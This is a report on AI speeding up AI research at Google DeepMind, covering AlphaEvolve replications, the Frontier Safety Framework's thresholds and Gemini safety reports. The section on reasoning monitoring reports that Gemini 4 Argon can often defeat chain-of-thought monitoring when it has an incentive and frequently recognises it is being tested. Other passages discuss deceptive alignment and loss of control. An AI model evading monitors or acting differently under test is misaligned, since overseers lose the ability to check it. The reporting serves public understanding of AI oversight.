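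Published mathematical results are less vulnerable to this problem because anyone can check the final object with a different program. For the 4×4 method, that means adding up 48 grids and confirming that all 4,096 numbers in the total are right. The same mistake could go unnoticed in a result checked only by the program that scored it.

### Open-source versions and simpler methods

Google did not let outside researchers use AlphaEvolve when it announced the system, so several groups built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by a team in Brazil and the United States. This version works much like AlphaEvolve. It sometimes shows the model a program's ancestors so that the model can refine one approach, and at other times it asks for a new approach, which it does more often when progress stalls.

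The team tested CodeEvolve on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's list, including packing circles and hexagons, spacing out points and two autocorrelation inequalities. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five, and set new records for packing 32 circles into a square and for one of the point problems. It did much worse on the autocorrelation inequalities. With the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve on both tests of packing circles into a square, at about a tenth of the cost of using a set of leading commercial models.

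This doesn't show that CodeEvolve is the better system, because Assumpção and colleagues compared their best runs with Google's published numbers, and the two systems had different computing budgets and language models. CodeEvolve's main tests used Gemini 2.5, a newer series than the Gemini 2.0 models in AlphaEvolve, and its developers knew the scores they had to beat. In a fairer comparison, they gave CodeEvolve and two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, the same model and budget. CodeEvolve found the best solution to six of the nine problems. The results do suggest that AlphaEvolve's performance on such problems doesn't depend on any secret technique or on the most powerful models.

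Much of the evolution may not be needed either. A program for packing circles might contain a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 500 rounds, and changing those two numbers could improve the result without any new idea. Pelleriti and colleagues found that such adjustments were the most common kind of edit. To test how far tuning could go, they took 36 programs from the middle of searches and changed only the numbers in them. They gave each program just 24 trials of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on the results so far.

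Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final result of the full search, and 13 of them matched or beat it. The largest difference was on a problem about spreading points out inside a triangle, where the full search scored 0.521 and a tuned program from midway through the search scored 0.886.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tried to repeat 36 breakthroughs by giving a language model the original prompt for each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. This suggests that the breakthroughs depended a good deal on the prompt, including the earlier programs in it, and partly on luck.

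These searches had only 100 rounds each, while AlphaEvolve may test thousands of programs, so the results may not apply to it. Tuning also needs a good starting program, which the evolutionary search had provided. But the results are further evidence that scores can rise without new ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues cite a study by Gideoni and others in which simple baselines matched elaborate evolutionary systems. Google DeepMind's own tests showed that AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, but they did not show whether tuning the numbers in an early program would have done as well.

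### How much people contributed

Setting up a search takes only hours, but getting a useful result can take much longer. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 11 mathematicians from universities in Europe and the United States used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. Many were revisions of earlier ones. One participant's records show short trial runs on a single problem, followed by runs that lasted several days.

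Much of the work went into designing the score. One user wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few flat slices as possible. At first the score was just the number of slices. Almost every change to a program left it the same, so AlphaEvolve couldn't identify the changes that helped. The user and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for slices that cut most of the edges, with a high penalty for each edge missed. The user warned that cutting 99% of the edges might be a very different problem from cutting all of them. To design the score, they had to understand both the mathematics and how AlphaEvolve searches.

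The tool also saved the participants work. An AI assistant wrote the first version of the scoring program, and one mathematician said that without this help "I would have never really gotten anywhere". Several participants published papers based on their results. But the researchers who ran the study work at Google DeepMind and gave the participants direct access to the developers. They didn't measure the hours people spent or compare the participants with mathematicians working without AlphaEvolve.

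Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. Two of their examples show how much a hint can matter. On difference bases, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the old record until the researchers gave it code for a known construction called a Singer difference set. The other problem was to find a Nikodym set with as few points as possible. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set.

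For a grid with q² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q of them. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without saying how. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached that target. If q is about 10,000, q log q is roughly 92,000, while q^1.5 is a million. Researchers can't give this kind of hint for an unsolved problem, because nobody yet knows what is possible.

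### What outsiders can't check

Google has published the 4×4 matrix multiplication method, the arrangement of 593 spheres and many other constructions, along with some of the code that found them, so anyone can test them without trusting Google or Gemini. Some researchers have also tried to improve them. One researcher compared several optimisation methods on the first autocorrelation problem, and none beat AlphaEvolve's 1.5032. Mario Krenn, who leads the Artificial Scientist Lab, told Scientific American that the AlphaEvolve paper was "quite spectacular".

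Davis found the savings inside Google impressive, but said he couldn't evaluate them in depth because the company hadn't given enough information. Google tested AlphaEvolve's solutions on workloads and matrix shapes that the search hadn't seen, which makes it less likely that the system exploited a flaw in the scoring, but Google also built the system, designed the tests and reported the results. Google Cloud customers' results can show whether the tool works in general, but not whether it saved 0.7% of Google's computing or 1% of Gemini's training time.

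Google printed the short scheduling rule in full, so another company could try it in its own data centres, though the saving would depend on that company's machines and jobs. An outsider would need Google's own records to confirm the 0.7% saving, and would have to time Gemini's training with the old and new kernels to confirm the 1% cut in training time.

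## 2024 to 2026: Safety rules for AI that speeds up AI research

Outsiders can't measure how much AI is speeding up Google's own AI research, so they depend on the company to notice if the speed-up becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind's rules for that case are in its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy it published in May 2024 and has since revised three times. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Some of these levels concern help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, and others concern AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

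### Why faster research is a risk

Google DeepMind explained its thinking in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper on preventing severe harm from AGI. The paper assumes that recursive self-improvement could plausibly accelerate progress, perhaps until people can no longer notice and fix problems quickly enough.

One reason to expect acceleration is that a laboratory can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, while a human researcher takes decades to grow up and train. The main reason for doubt, given by Cunningham and colleagues, is that ideas may get harder to find and other inputs may run short. The laboratory's researchers treat acceleration as a possibility to prepare for, not a forecast. Because it would leave little time to design safeguards, they want ones they can put in place quickly, and they expect AI to do some of the safety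 work.

They also assume that gradual increases in computing and research effort won't cause sudden large jumps in ability. Testing at intervals depends on this assumption. If it holds, a laboratory that tests its models after each fixed increase in computing should see a dangerous ability coming, even if progress becomes very fast in calendar time.

### The two levels

Google DeepMind described the first version of the framework, a six-page document, as exploratory. It had two levels for machine-learning research, and so does version 3.1, which came out on 17 April 2026. The table compares the definitions in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2024 with those in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

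| | Version 1.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up research | Level 1: "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Acceleration level 1: "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Taking over research | Level 2: could carry out the whole process of AI research and development by itself, "at a fraction of human labor costs" | Automation level 1: can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |

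A model now reaches the acceleration level later than it would have in 2024. Then, it only had to be able to speed up research, whether or not Google had used it that way. Under version 3.1, a model reaches the level only after Google has used it and progress has already sped up. Google DeepMind has also removed the example of a threefold gain and gives no figure for "substantially".

AI may reach the automation level sooner than under the 2024 definition, which required an AI team to be much cheaper than the human one, because an AI team that costs the same now counts.

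In 2024 Google DeepMind warned that full automation of AI research might lead to "hyperbolic growth" in AI capabilities. Exponential growth means doubling at fixed intervals. In a simple kind of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Chips, electricity and experiments would run short well before that, but even three or four such doublings would leave regulators and safety researchers very little time to respond.

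The laboratory published two other versions in between. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, version 2.0 from February 2025 added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers'. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend).

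Version 3.1 groups the risks from AI research with those from misalignment. The two overlap inside the laboratory, where a model that does AI research may have access to the code and training of its successors. The new version also adds a lower "tracked" level for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control without further safeguards.

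### Warning thresholds and the response

In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time "effective compute" rose sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, so that it would have time to prepare before a model acquired a dangerous ability. Effective compute is a single number that combines a model's size, its training data, the computing it used and improvements in algorithms. Sixfold growth corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The tests had to trigger a warning while the model was still at least one sixfold increase below the critical level. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, it should trigger the warning by the time it reaches 10.

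Version 3.1 sets no fixed intervals between tests. Each critical level has an "alert threshold" slightly below it, meant to show when a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind can test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. It does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version if the model's abilities have grown enough to put the earlier conclusion in doubt.

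The response has several steps:

1. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind works out how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from the level, the plan may be to reset the threshold.
2. If the model has reached the level, staff build safeguards, such as monitoring the model and limiting what it can do, and test whether they are strong enough.
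3. They write a safety case, an argument that reviewers can assess for why the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable.
4. An internal governance body decides whether to accept it. Without its approval, Google can't release the model or put it to high-risk uses inside the company. Automating machine-learning research is one of the listed examples of high-risk use.

Google DeepMind also recommends how well to protect a model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For a model at the acceleration level, it recommends security level 3, which includes preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone. For the automation level, it recommends level 4, with further measures to isolate the weights, because a thief with enough chips could use the model to build something much more powerful. It thinks the acceleration level needs less protection because it expects a speed-up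 to come from many models built into the laboratory's working methods, so the weights of one model would be less useful to a thief.

These rules leave the company considerable discretion. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Version 3.1 instead lists the conditions under which a risk is acceptable. A model can meet the security condition with less than the recommended protection if, for instance, other developers protect similar models to the same degree. Google DeepMind argues that strict security does little for society if only one company adopts it, and a thief would indeed choose the least protected of several similar models. But the clause also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others.

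Critics wanted firmer commitments in the first version of the framework. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, compared that version with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What Google reported about Gemini

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke commitments it had made at a July 2023 meeting convened by the Biden administration and at an international summit in 2024. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, described a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon".

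Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from the research organisation METR. Human experts have attempted the same tasks, so the model's results can be compared with theirs. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Google DeepMind concluded that 2.5 Pro had reached neither of the levels the company then called "autonomy" and "uplift".

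People choose the questions in RE-Bench, as they do in Anthropic's speed test for Claude, so a model could score as well as an expert and still be far from replacing a research team.

The safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro came out more promptly, with the model card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) both appearing in November 2025. But on 29 July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model listed under safety reports on the company's *Frontier safety* page. By then Google had released several newer models, each with a shorter model card, including Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May (Google DeepMind, *Model cards*). The framework allows this if a new version isn't much more capable than the last one that Google assessed in full.

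Gemini 4 Argon was a bigger step. Google gave it to a group of trusted cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced. The safety report has 217 pages and includes, for the first time, an assessment of how far Google DeepMind has automated its own machine-learning research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists two findings:

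- "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D."
- "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved."

Both can be true, just as making a kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The findings also imply that Gemini 3 Pro, which was almost a year older, had not caused the acceleration that the framework describes. The report is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's statement a month later that self-improvement was behind the recent leap in Google's models.

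Google DeepMind was less sure about other risks. According to the report's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon*, the laboratory can't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. It also can't rule out that Argon is approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The summary doesn't include either of the research levels among these.

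### Keeping AI reasoning readable

As agents take over more of the coding and experiments, people can't review everything the agents do. One way to supervise them is to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Another AI system can read this text as it appears and alert a person if the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. Google DeepMind lists this monitoring among the safeguards it may add for high-risk internal uses, and in the Argon report it calls the method one of its most effective.

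Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If developers trained a model to avoid alerts, it might learn to write reasoning that looks innocent without changing its behaviour. Google DeepMind says it therefore avoids training directly against its monitors, though it uses their alerts to strengthen its systems. It also urged other companies to "preserve reasoning transparency".

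The request makes sense because one company can't protect this safeguard alone. If a developer gained some performance by making its models' reasoning unreadable, its competitors would be under pressure to do the same.

Monitoring may already be getting harder. Mowshowitz reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has an incentive to. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, which is some reassurance because Google would most want to supervise it during difficult research. He also notes that Argon recognises far more often than earlier models that it is being tested. That is a problem for the whole framework, because test results can be misleading if a model behaves differently during tests.

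### Can the rules catch a gradual speed-up?

Google DeepMind decides which tests to run, what counts as a pass and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, written in April 2026 about OpenAI's model, Hashim objected to "a private company grading its own homework" and argued that no frontier developer should make the final decision about releasing its models. Google used outside testers for Gemini 3 Pro but did not name them, and Mowshowitz complained that he could not verify that they were reputable.

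The Argon report has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none for machine-learning research. Google DeepMind argues that criminals may try much harder than its testers to get a model to help with cyberattacks, but that anyone doing AI research is unlikely to try much harder than its own staff, so its own progress is good evidence of what its models can do. That is a sensible reason to look at internal records, but it also means that outsiders are least able to see the best evidence. Google was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, and Hassabis has proposed a standards body for the industry.

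A speed-up is also hard to measure. Suppose better algorithms normally halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. Over three months, the requirement falls by about 16%. If AI makes progress three times as fast, the requirement falls by about 41%, which should be easy to notice. But if AI makes progress 30% faster, the requirement falls by about 20%, and a few good or bad ideas could easily hide the difference of four percentage points. Google would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of new chips and extra staff.

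Because the acceleration level is based on what has actually happened, a model can't reach it just by doing well on a benchmark. But if AI did start to speed up its own progress, Google would confirm it only once it was under way. The alert thresholds are supposed to give earlier notice, and for this level they would have to rely on less direct signs, such as test scores and expert judgement.

Many small gains could also add up without any one model standing out. If 20 tools each made research 3% faster and their effects multiplied, research would go about 80% faster. AlphaEvolve, coding assistants and better chips all contribute, but most of the framework's rules apply to individual models.

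Google DeepMind has partly dealt with this. Its tests are supposed to include the software and extra computing that people would add to a model. It also compares a new version with the last one it assessed in full, so a series of small upgrades can't go unnoticed just because each differs little from the one before. The new assessment in the Argon report covers automation across the laboratory, not just what one model can do, so it could detect the combined effect of 20 tools.

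Broad assessments of this kind still depend on judgement. Mowshowitz argues that they work if a company has a strong safety culture and fail if its leaders only want to look safe. He finds the decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far, but says none of the companies will commit to anything.

Another weakness is that the full assessment is due before a model's first external release, although a model can speed up AI research as soon as staff start using it. When Google introduced Argon, its engineers were already using it to debug, migrate large codebases and design algorithms, and a team of Argon agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in the company's data centres. The framework calls for checks on earlier versions during development, and for approval of high-risk internal use once a model has reached a tracked or critical level. But a model can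 help build its successor without that approval if Google has not yet found it to be at either level.

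## 2023 to 2026: The leaders' AGI dates and their doubts about a closed loop

Google DeepMind's safety rules can only help if the laboratory has time to apply them, which depends partly on when AGI arrives and whether AI can build its own successors before then. Between December 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis moved his predicted date for AGI at least two years earlier. He was less sure about self-improvement, and in January 2026 he called the full closing of the loop "an unknown".

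### The dates

Hassabis's forecast for human-level AI moved further away between 2023 and 2025, then closer in 2026. In May 2023 he said it could be "just a few years" away, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. In 2025 he was talking about five to ten years, according to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind's CEO says AI could repeat the toxic pitfalls*, and he gave Axios the same range that December. By October 2026 he had cut it to two to three years in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

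By then he no longer ran the laboratory from day to day. Under a change announced in August, he had become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Kavukcuoglu had taken over as head of Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu has avoided dates. After the release of Gemini 3 he told the *Financial Times* that nobody yet had a recipe for AGI, according to Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities*. In November 2026 he told the paper that AGI was still the laboratory's guiding ambition. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that the term has no universally agreed definition.

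Shane Legg, the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, who popularised the term, is its other co-founder still working on AGI forecasts. *The arrival of AGI*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, covers his scale from "minimal" to "full" AGI and his dates for each level. An automatic video summary from Summify lists a 50/50 chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI years later. That fits Legg's scale, but the summary does not name the speaker, so the figure is less certain than the others in this table.

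| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Kind of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hassabis | Could be "just a few years" away | Human-level intelligence |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | All human cognitive abilities |
| December 2025 | Legg (second-hand) | Even odds by 2028 | Minimal AGI |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | 50% by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" | All human cognitive abilities, and working robots |
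| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | One to two years, "maybe a little longer" | Better than people at everything |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | About 2030, possibly 2029 | All human cognitive abilities |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | All human cognitive abilities |
| November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | No date | At least as good as people at most tasks |

Hassabis's two AGI timelines from January are slightly inconsistent. A 50% chance by the end of 2030 means AGI is as likely as not to arrive within five years, while "five to 10 years" means it would arrive after that. The 50% was a forecast from 2025 that the moderator read back to him, and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline".

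In December 2025 his forecast was five to ten years, or the end of 2030 to the end of 2035. In October 2026 it was two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. In ten months the early end of the range had moved about two years earlier and the late end about six years earlier.

Amodei's predicted date hardly changed. In January 2025 he predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A year later he said one to two years, which again means 2027 to early 2028. By October, Hassabis's range was less than two years later than Amodei's.

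It's harder to tell what changed Hassabis's mind. Tom's Guide credits the progress of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. But in a 2026 interview transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, when his date was still "like 2030", he said AGI would need continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory, all of which were unsolved. In October, Tom's Guide still listed these as problems to be solved.

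### What counts as AGI

For Hassabis, AGI must match the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January 2026 he said current systems were "nowhere near" that standard, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He also expects AGI to include robots that work in the physical world.

Kavukcuoglu's goal is AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks, according to the South Korean newspaper 세계일보's report on his November interview, *구글 딥마인드 수장 "AI 선두권 복귀"…AGI 개발 속도*. A model that did nearly every office job well but never produced a new scientific theory could meet that goal and fail Hassabis's test.

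Hassabis has suggested a way to test for the highest creativity. In The Free Press Journal's account, researchers would train a system on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), the system would instead have knowledge up to 1901, and the test would be whether it could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

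Either version would be difficult to run. The developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, and a model limited to such old texts would have far less data than Gemini. Einstein published the equivalence principle, one of the main ideas behind general relativity, in 1907, so the 1911 version would give the system part of the answer. Co-Scientist's test on bacterial DNA had a similar weakness, because the system could read the Imperial group's earlier papers.

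### The dates in proportion

Hassabis is known as cautious mainly in comparison with his competitors. According to Kahn, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that AI is already beginning to move past AGI towards superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

When Hassabis said "just a few years" in May 2023, experts' estimates for AGI ranged from a few years to a few decades, according to Bove. Hassabis's latest date, 2028 or 2029, is near the early end of that range.

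The Free Press Journal compared his October forecast with Amodei's and noted that their definitions differ and that agreement on a number doesn't prove it right. Laboratory heads know their unreleased systems but also have reasons to make their products sound important.

### Dean and Shazeer on chips and algorithms

When AGI arrives depends partly on how much AI can speed up its own development. In February 2025, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the three co-leads of Gemini, discussed feedback loops with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models.

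One loop they described runs between hardware and algorithms. In the transcript from Metacast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), they explain that arithmetic on modern chips uses far fewer resources than moving data. Matrix multiplication suits these chips well. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications on only 2n² numbers. If n is 1,000, the chip does a billion multiplications on two million numbers, or 500 for each number it has to fetch. Deep learning took off largely because it consists of operations like this, and Google then built TPUs to do them faster.

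Numerical precision is another example. If a chip designer asks an algorithm designer whether to use less precise arithmetic, the algorithm designer will probably say no, because rounding adds risk. Neither then learns that a less precise chip might run the model three times as fast. Google built its first TPU around 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, without being sure the models would work. By 2025 engineers were using 4-bit numbers, which have 16.

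People make the decisions in this loop, and each round can take years. Dean and Shazeer noted that improvements in chip manufacturing were arriving every three years instead of every two. A loop's speed depends on both how long each round takes and how much it gains. Doubling performance every three years is growth of about 26% a year, while adding 3% every month is about 43%. Software improvements of the kind AlphaEvolve finds could therefore matter more than new chips, even if each one is much smaller.

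The conversation also covered automated chip design and an "intelligence explosion". Patel playfully introduced Shazeer as wanting "a million automated researchers running in the Google datacenter" and expecting the world economy to grow a hundredfold soon. Patel's summary is much closer to Amodei's view of the loop than to Hassabis's.

### The exchange at Davos

Amodei and Hassabis discussed the loop on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated the half-hour session, and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) is a record of it.

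Amodei argued that models good at coding and AI research would help build the next generation, which would speed up the one after. Some Anthropic engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to 12 months. He said AI couldn't speed up every part of the loop, because making chips and training models take time. Still, he found it hard to see how AI could take more than a few years to match Nobel laureates in many fields.

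Hassabis agreed that progress had been remarkable. His answer, in the World Economic Forum's transcript, had four main parts:

1. Code and mathematics are easier to automate because their results can be verified.
2. Natural science is harder, because a prediction about a chemical or a law of physics may need an experiment.
3. Coming up with a good question or theory is "much much harder" than solving an existing problem.
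4. Closing the loop is probably possible, but "you may need AGI itself" to do it in some domains.

He added that robots and other hardware might limit the speed of self-improvement. But for code and mathematics, he said, "I can definitely see that working." He thought AI would need other advances, such as continual learning and models of the physical world, if self-improvement alone wasn't enough. Both men said that AI systems building AI systems was the development to watch over the next year, and they would have welcomed a slower pace.

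The phrase "closing the loop" has two meanings here. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety specialist who introduced the Forum's recording, used it to describe a system that acts, observes the results and adapts, as a coding agent already does when it runs tests and fixes its mistakes. Amodei and Hassabis were discussing the much harder task of building better AI without a person in the process.

They disagree mainly about the order of events. Amodei expects the loop to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. If Hassabis is right that closing the loop requires AGI, a closed loop can't produce the first AGI, although partial automation could still bring it closer.

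But AI might not need to meet Hassabis's full definition to build its successor. It would have to be very good at AI research, most of which happens on computers, though it wouldn't have to control a robot, write a great novel or match Einstein. Hassabis's phrase "in some domains" leaves room for this.

### How the argument held up in 2026

Hassabis was right about code and mathematics. By September, AI had saturated the hardest level of FrontierMath, and Claude had reportedly formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, said coding already felt like narrow superintelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. He expected similar abilities in mathematics, finance and science well before AGI.

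Amodei's forecast for software engineers was partly right. By May, four months after Davos, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but people still chose the goals and checked the results.

AI research is harder to check than code. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a program runs faster, or whether a change helps a small model. The same change may not help a full-size model, and the surest way to find out is an expensive training run. Checking is harder still because nobody has a fast and reliable score for general intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues call the Evaluation Problem.

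Drug discovery supports what Hassabis said about experiments, because better predictions had not removed the years of work between a promising molecule and a patient. Isomorphic Labs, which he also runs, started in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's advances into medicines, and raised $2.1bn in May 2026. In October 2026 the company still had not begun its first human trial, which it planned for the end of the year, according to The Paper, a Chinese news site.

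This is a weaker argument against self-improvement, because AI research doesn't need cells or patients. Its main limits are the ones Amodei mentioned, chips and training time. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, including four months of training runs and waiting for chips. If AI did everything else instantly, the next model would still take four months, so development could be at most three times as fast. To speed it up more, AI would also have to shorten training, as AlphaEvolve did by 1%.

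There is less evidence about whether AI systems can ask good questions, partly because people usually choose the question before giving a system any work. Anthropic found large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals, and only one of Co-Scientist's 12 ideas for correcting batch effects beat every published method. The AI co-mathematician is a partial exception, since it corrected one of Bérczi's conjectures before trying to prove it.

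AI could also compensate for poor judgement by trying more ideas. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and only one in 50 of an AI system's, the AI has to test ten times as many for the same number of successes. That is easy when each test takes a second, as it does for some of AlphaEvolve's problems, but it may cost too much when each test occupies thousands of chips for a week. The premise therefore matters most where experiments are very expensive, as they are with large AI models.

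Events in 2026 did not settle whether closing the loop requires AGI. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon found that people were still involved in its AI research, and Mathur reported in November that Google intended to keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control. If a company keeps people involved by choice, their involvement doesn't show that AI still needs them.

### Soft self-improvement

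Hassabis used the phrase "soft self-improvement" in May 2026, when Axios interviewed him after Google's developer conference. At the conference, he had said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", a term for the point at which AI improves faster than people can understand or control. He told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" words to get governments, economists and the public to prepare.

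Hassabis was more modest about progress so far. He said coding agents were helping engineers get more done but, in Axios's paraphrase, AI systems were not yet improving on their own. He said all the leading laboratories were focused on recursive self-improvement, which would bring "clear gains in terms of speed of your research" as well as risks.

Soft self-improvement can still have a large effect. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code and agents make coding five times as fast. The same work then takes 68% of the time (60% + 8%), so the engineers get about 47% more done. If they use some of the extra time to build better agents, the gains can feed back, as in Burtsev's model, even though people make all the decisions.

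The boundary between soft and recursive self-improvement is therefore unclear. Axios described the recursive kind as systems that materially accelerate their own development, and a good enough coding agent could do that even with engineers directing every step. Hassabis did not quantify the engineers' productivity gains. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the gains engineers reported were still too small for acceleration to sustain itself.

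## 2023 to 2026: Warnings about self-improvement and races

Hassabis has warned since at least 2023 that people could lose control of advanced AI, though at first he said little about how it might happen. By July 2026 he named recursively self-improving systems as a coming danger, and he thought companies and countries were racing ahead faster than anyone could understand the technology. Over those three years his proposed remedy changed from an international panel of scientists to an American body that could test AI models and coordinate a slowdown.

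### From a scientific panel to a slower pace

In October 2023 Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world had to take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and must not be as slow to respond. Futurism's *Google AI Boss Says AI Is an Existential Threat to Humankind* reported that he mentioned bioweapons and a superintelligent system that goes rogue. He wanted an independent body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments but has no power to regulate. The day after the interview appeared, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $10m fund for AI safety research.

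As Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park soon afterwards, Hassabis told the BBC that AI posed three kinds of threat: AI that produces misinformation or biased results, deliberate misuse, and a future AGI that people fail to control or to give the right goals. He did not list competition between AI developers. He said each threat needed a different solution on a different timescale, but that work on all three had to start immediately, according to the Saudi news site Sabq. He also rejected Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things.

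A year later, Hassabis described AI's effect on the pace of progress as a benefit. Writing in *Fortune* with James Manyika, another senior Google executive, he predicted that discoveries would build on each other in a "virtuous cycle" (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024). They believed that human ingenuity would solve the technical and ethical problems "with enough time and care".

By January 2026 Hassabis was less sure there would be enough time. On the Davos panel with Amodei, he called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. But he said it would be much harder to make AI safe if separate projects were racing each other. He suggested a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could adjust, which he said would require coordination. He also wanted countries to agree on minimum safety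 standards for releasing AI.

Amodei wished he could slow down to match Hassabis's longer timeline. When the moderator told him he could just do it, he replied that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. The competition would then be "between me and Demis", which he was confident they could work out.

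### "Foothills of the singularity"

Hassabis's remark about the "foothills of the singularity" closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026, after more than two hours of product announcements. He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the remark, and that he wanted to be authentic about what he thought of AGI. To him, the singularity "means the era that we're in". That is much milder than the usual meaning, which would make his remark a forecast of runaway self-improvement.

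He gave Semafor more ordinary evidence, saying that agents were becoming useful, coding was starting to work properly, and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. He admitted to Axios that the words were deliberately provocative, which makes it harder to tell how literally he meant them.

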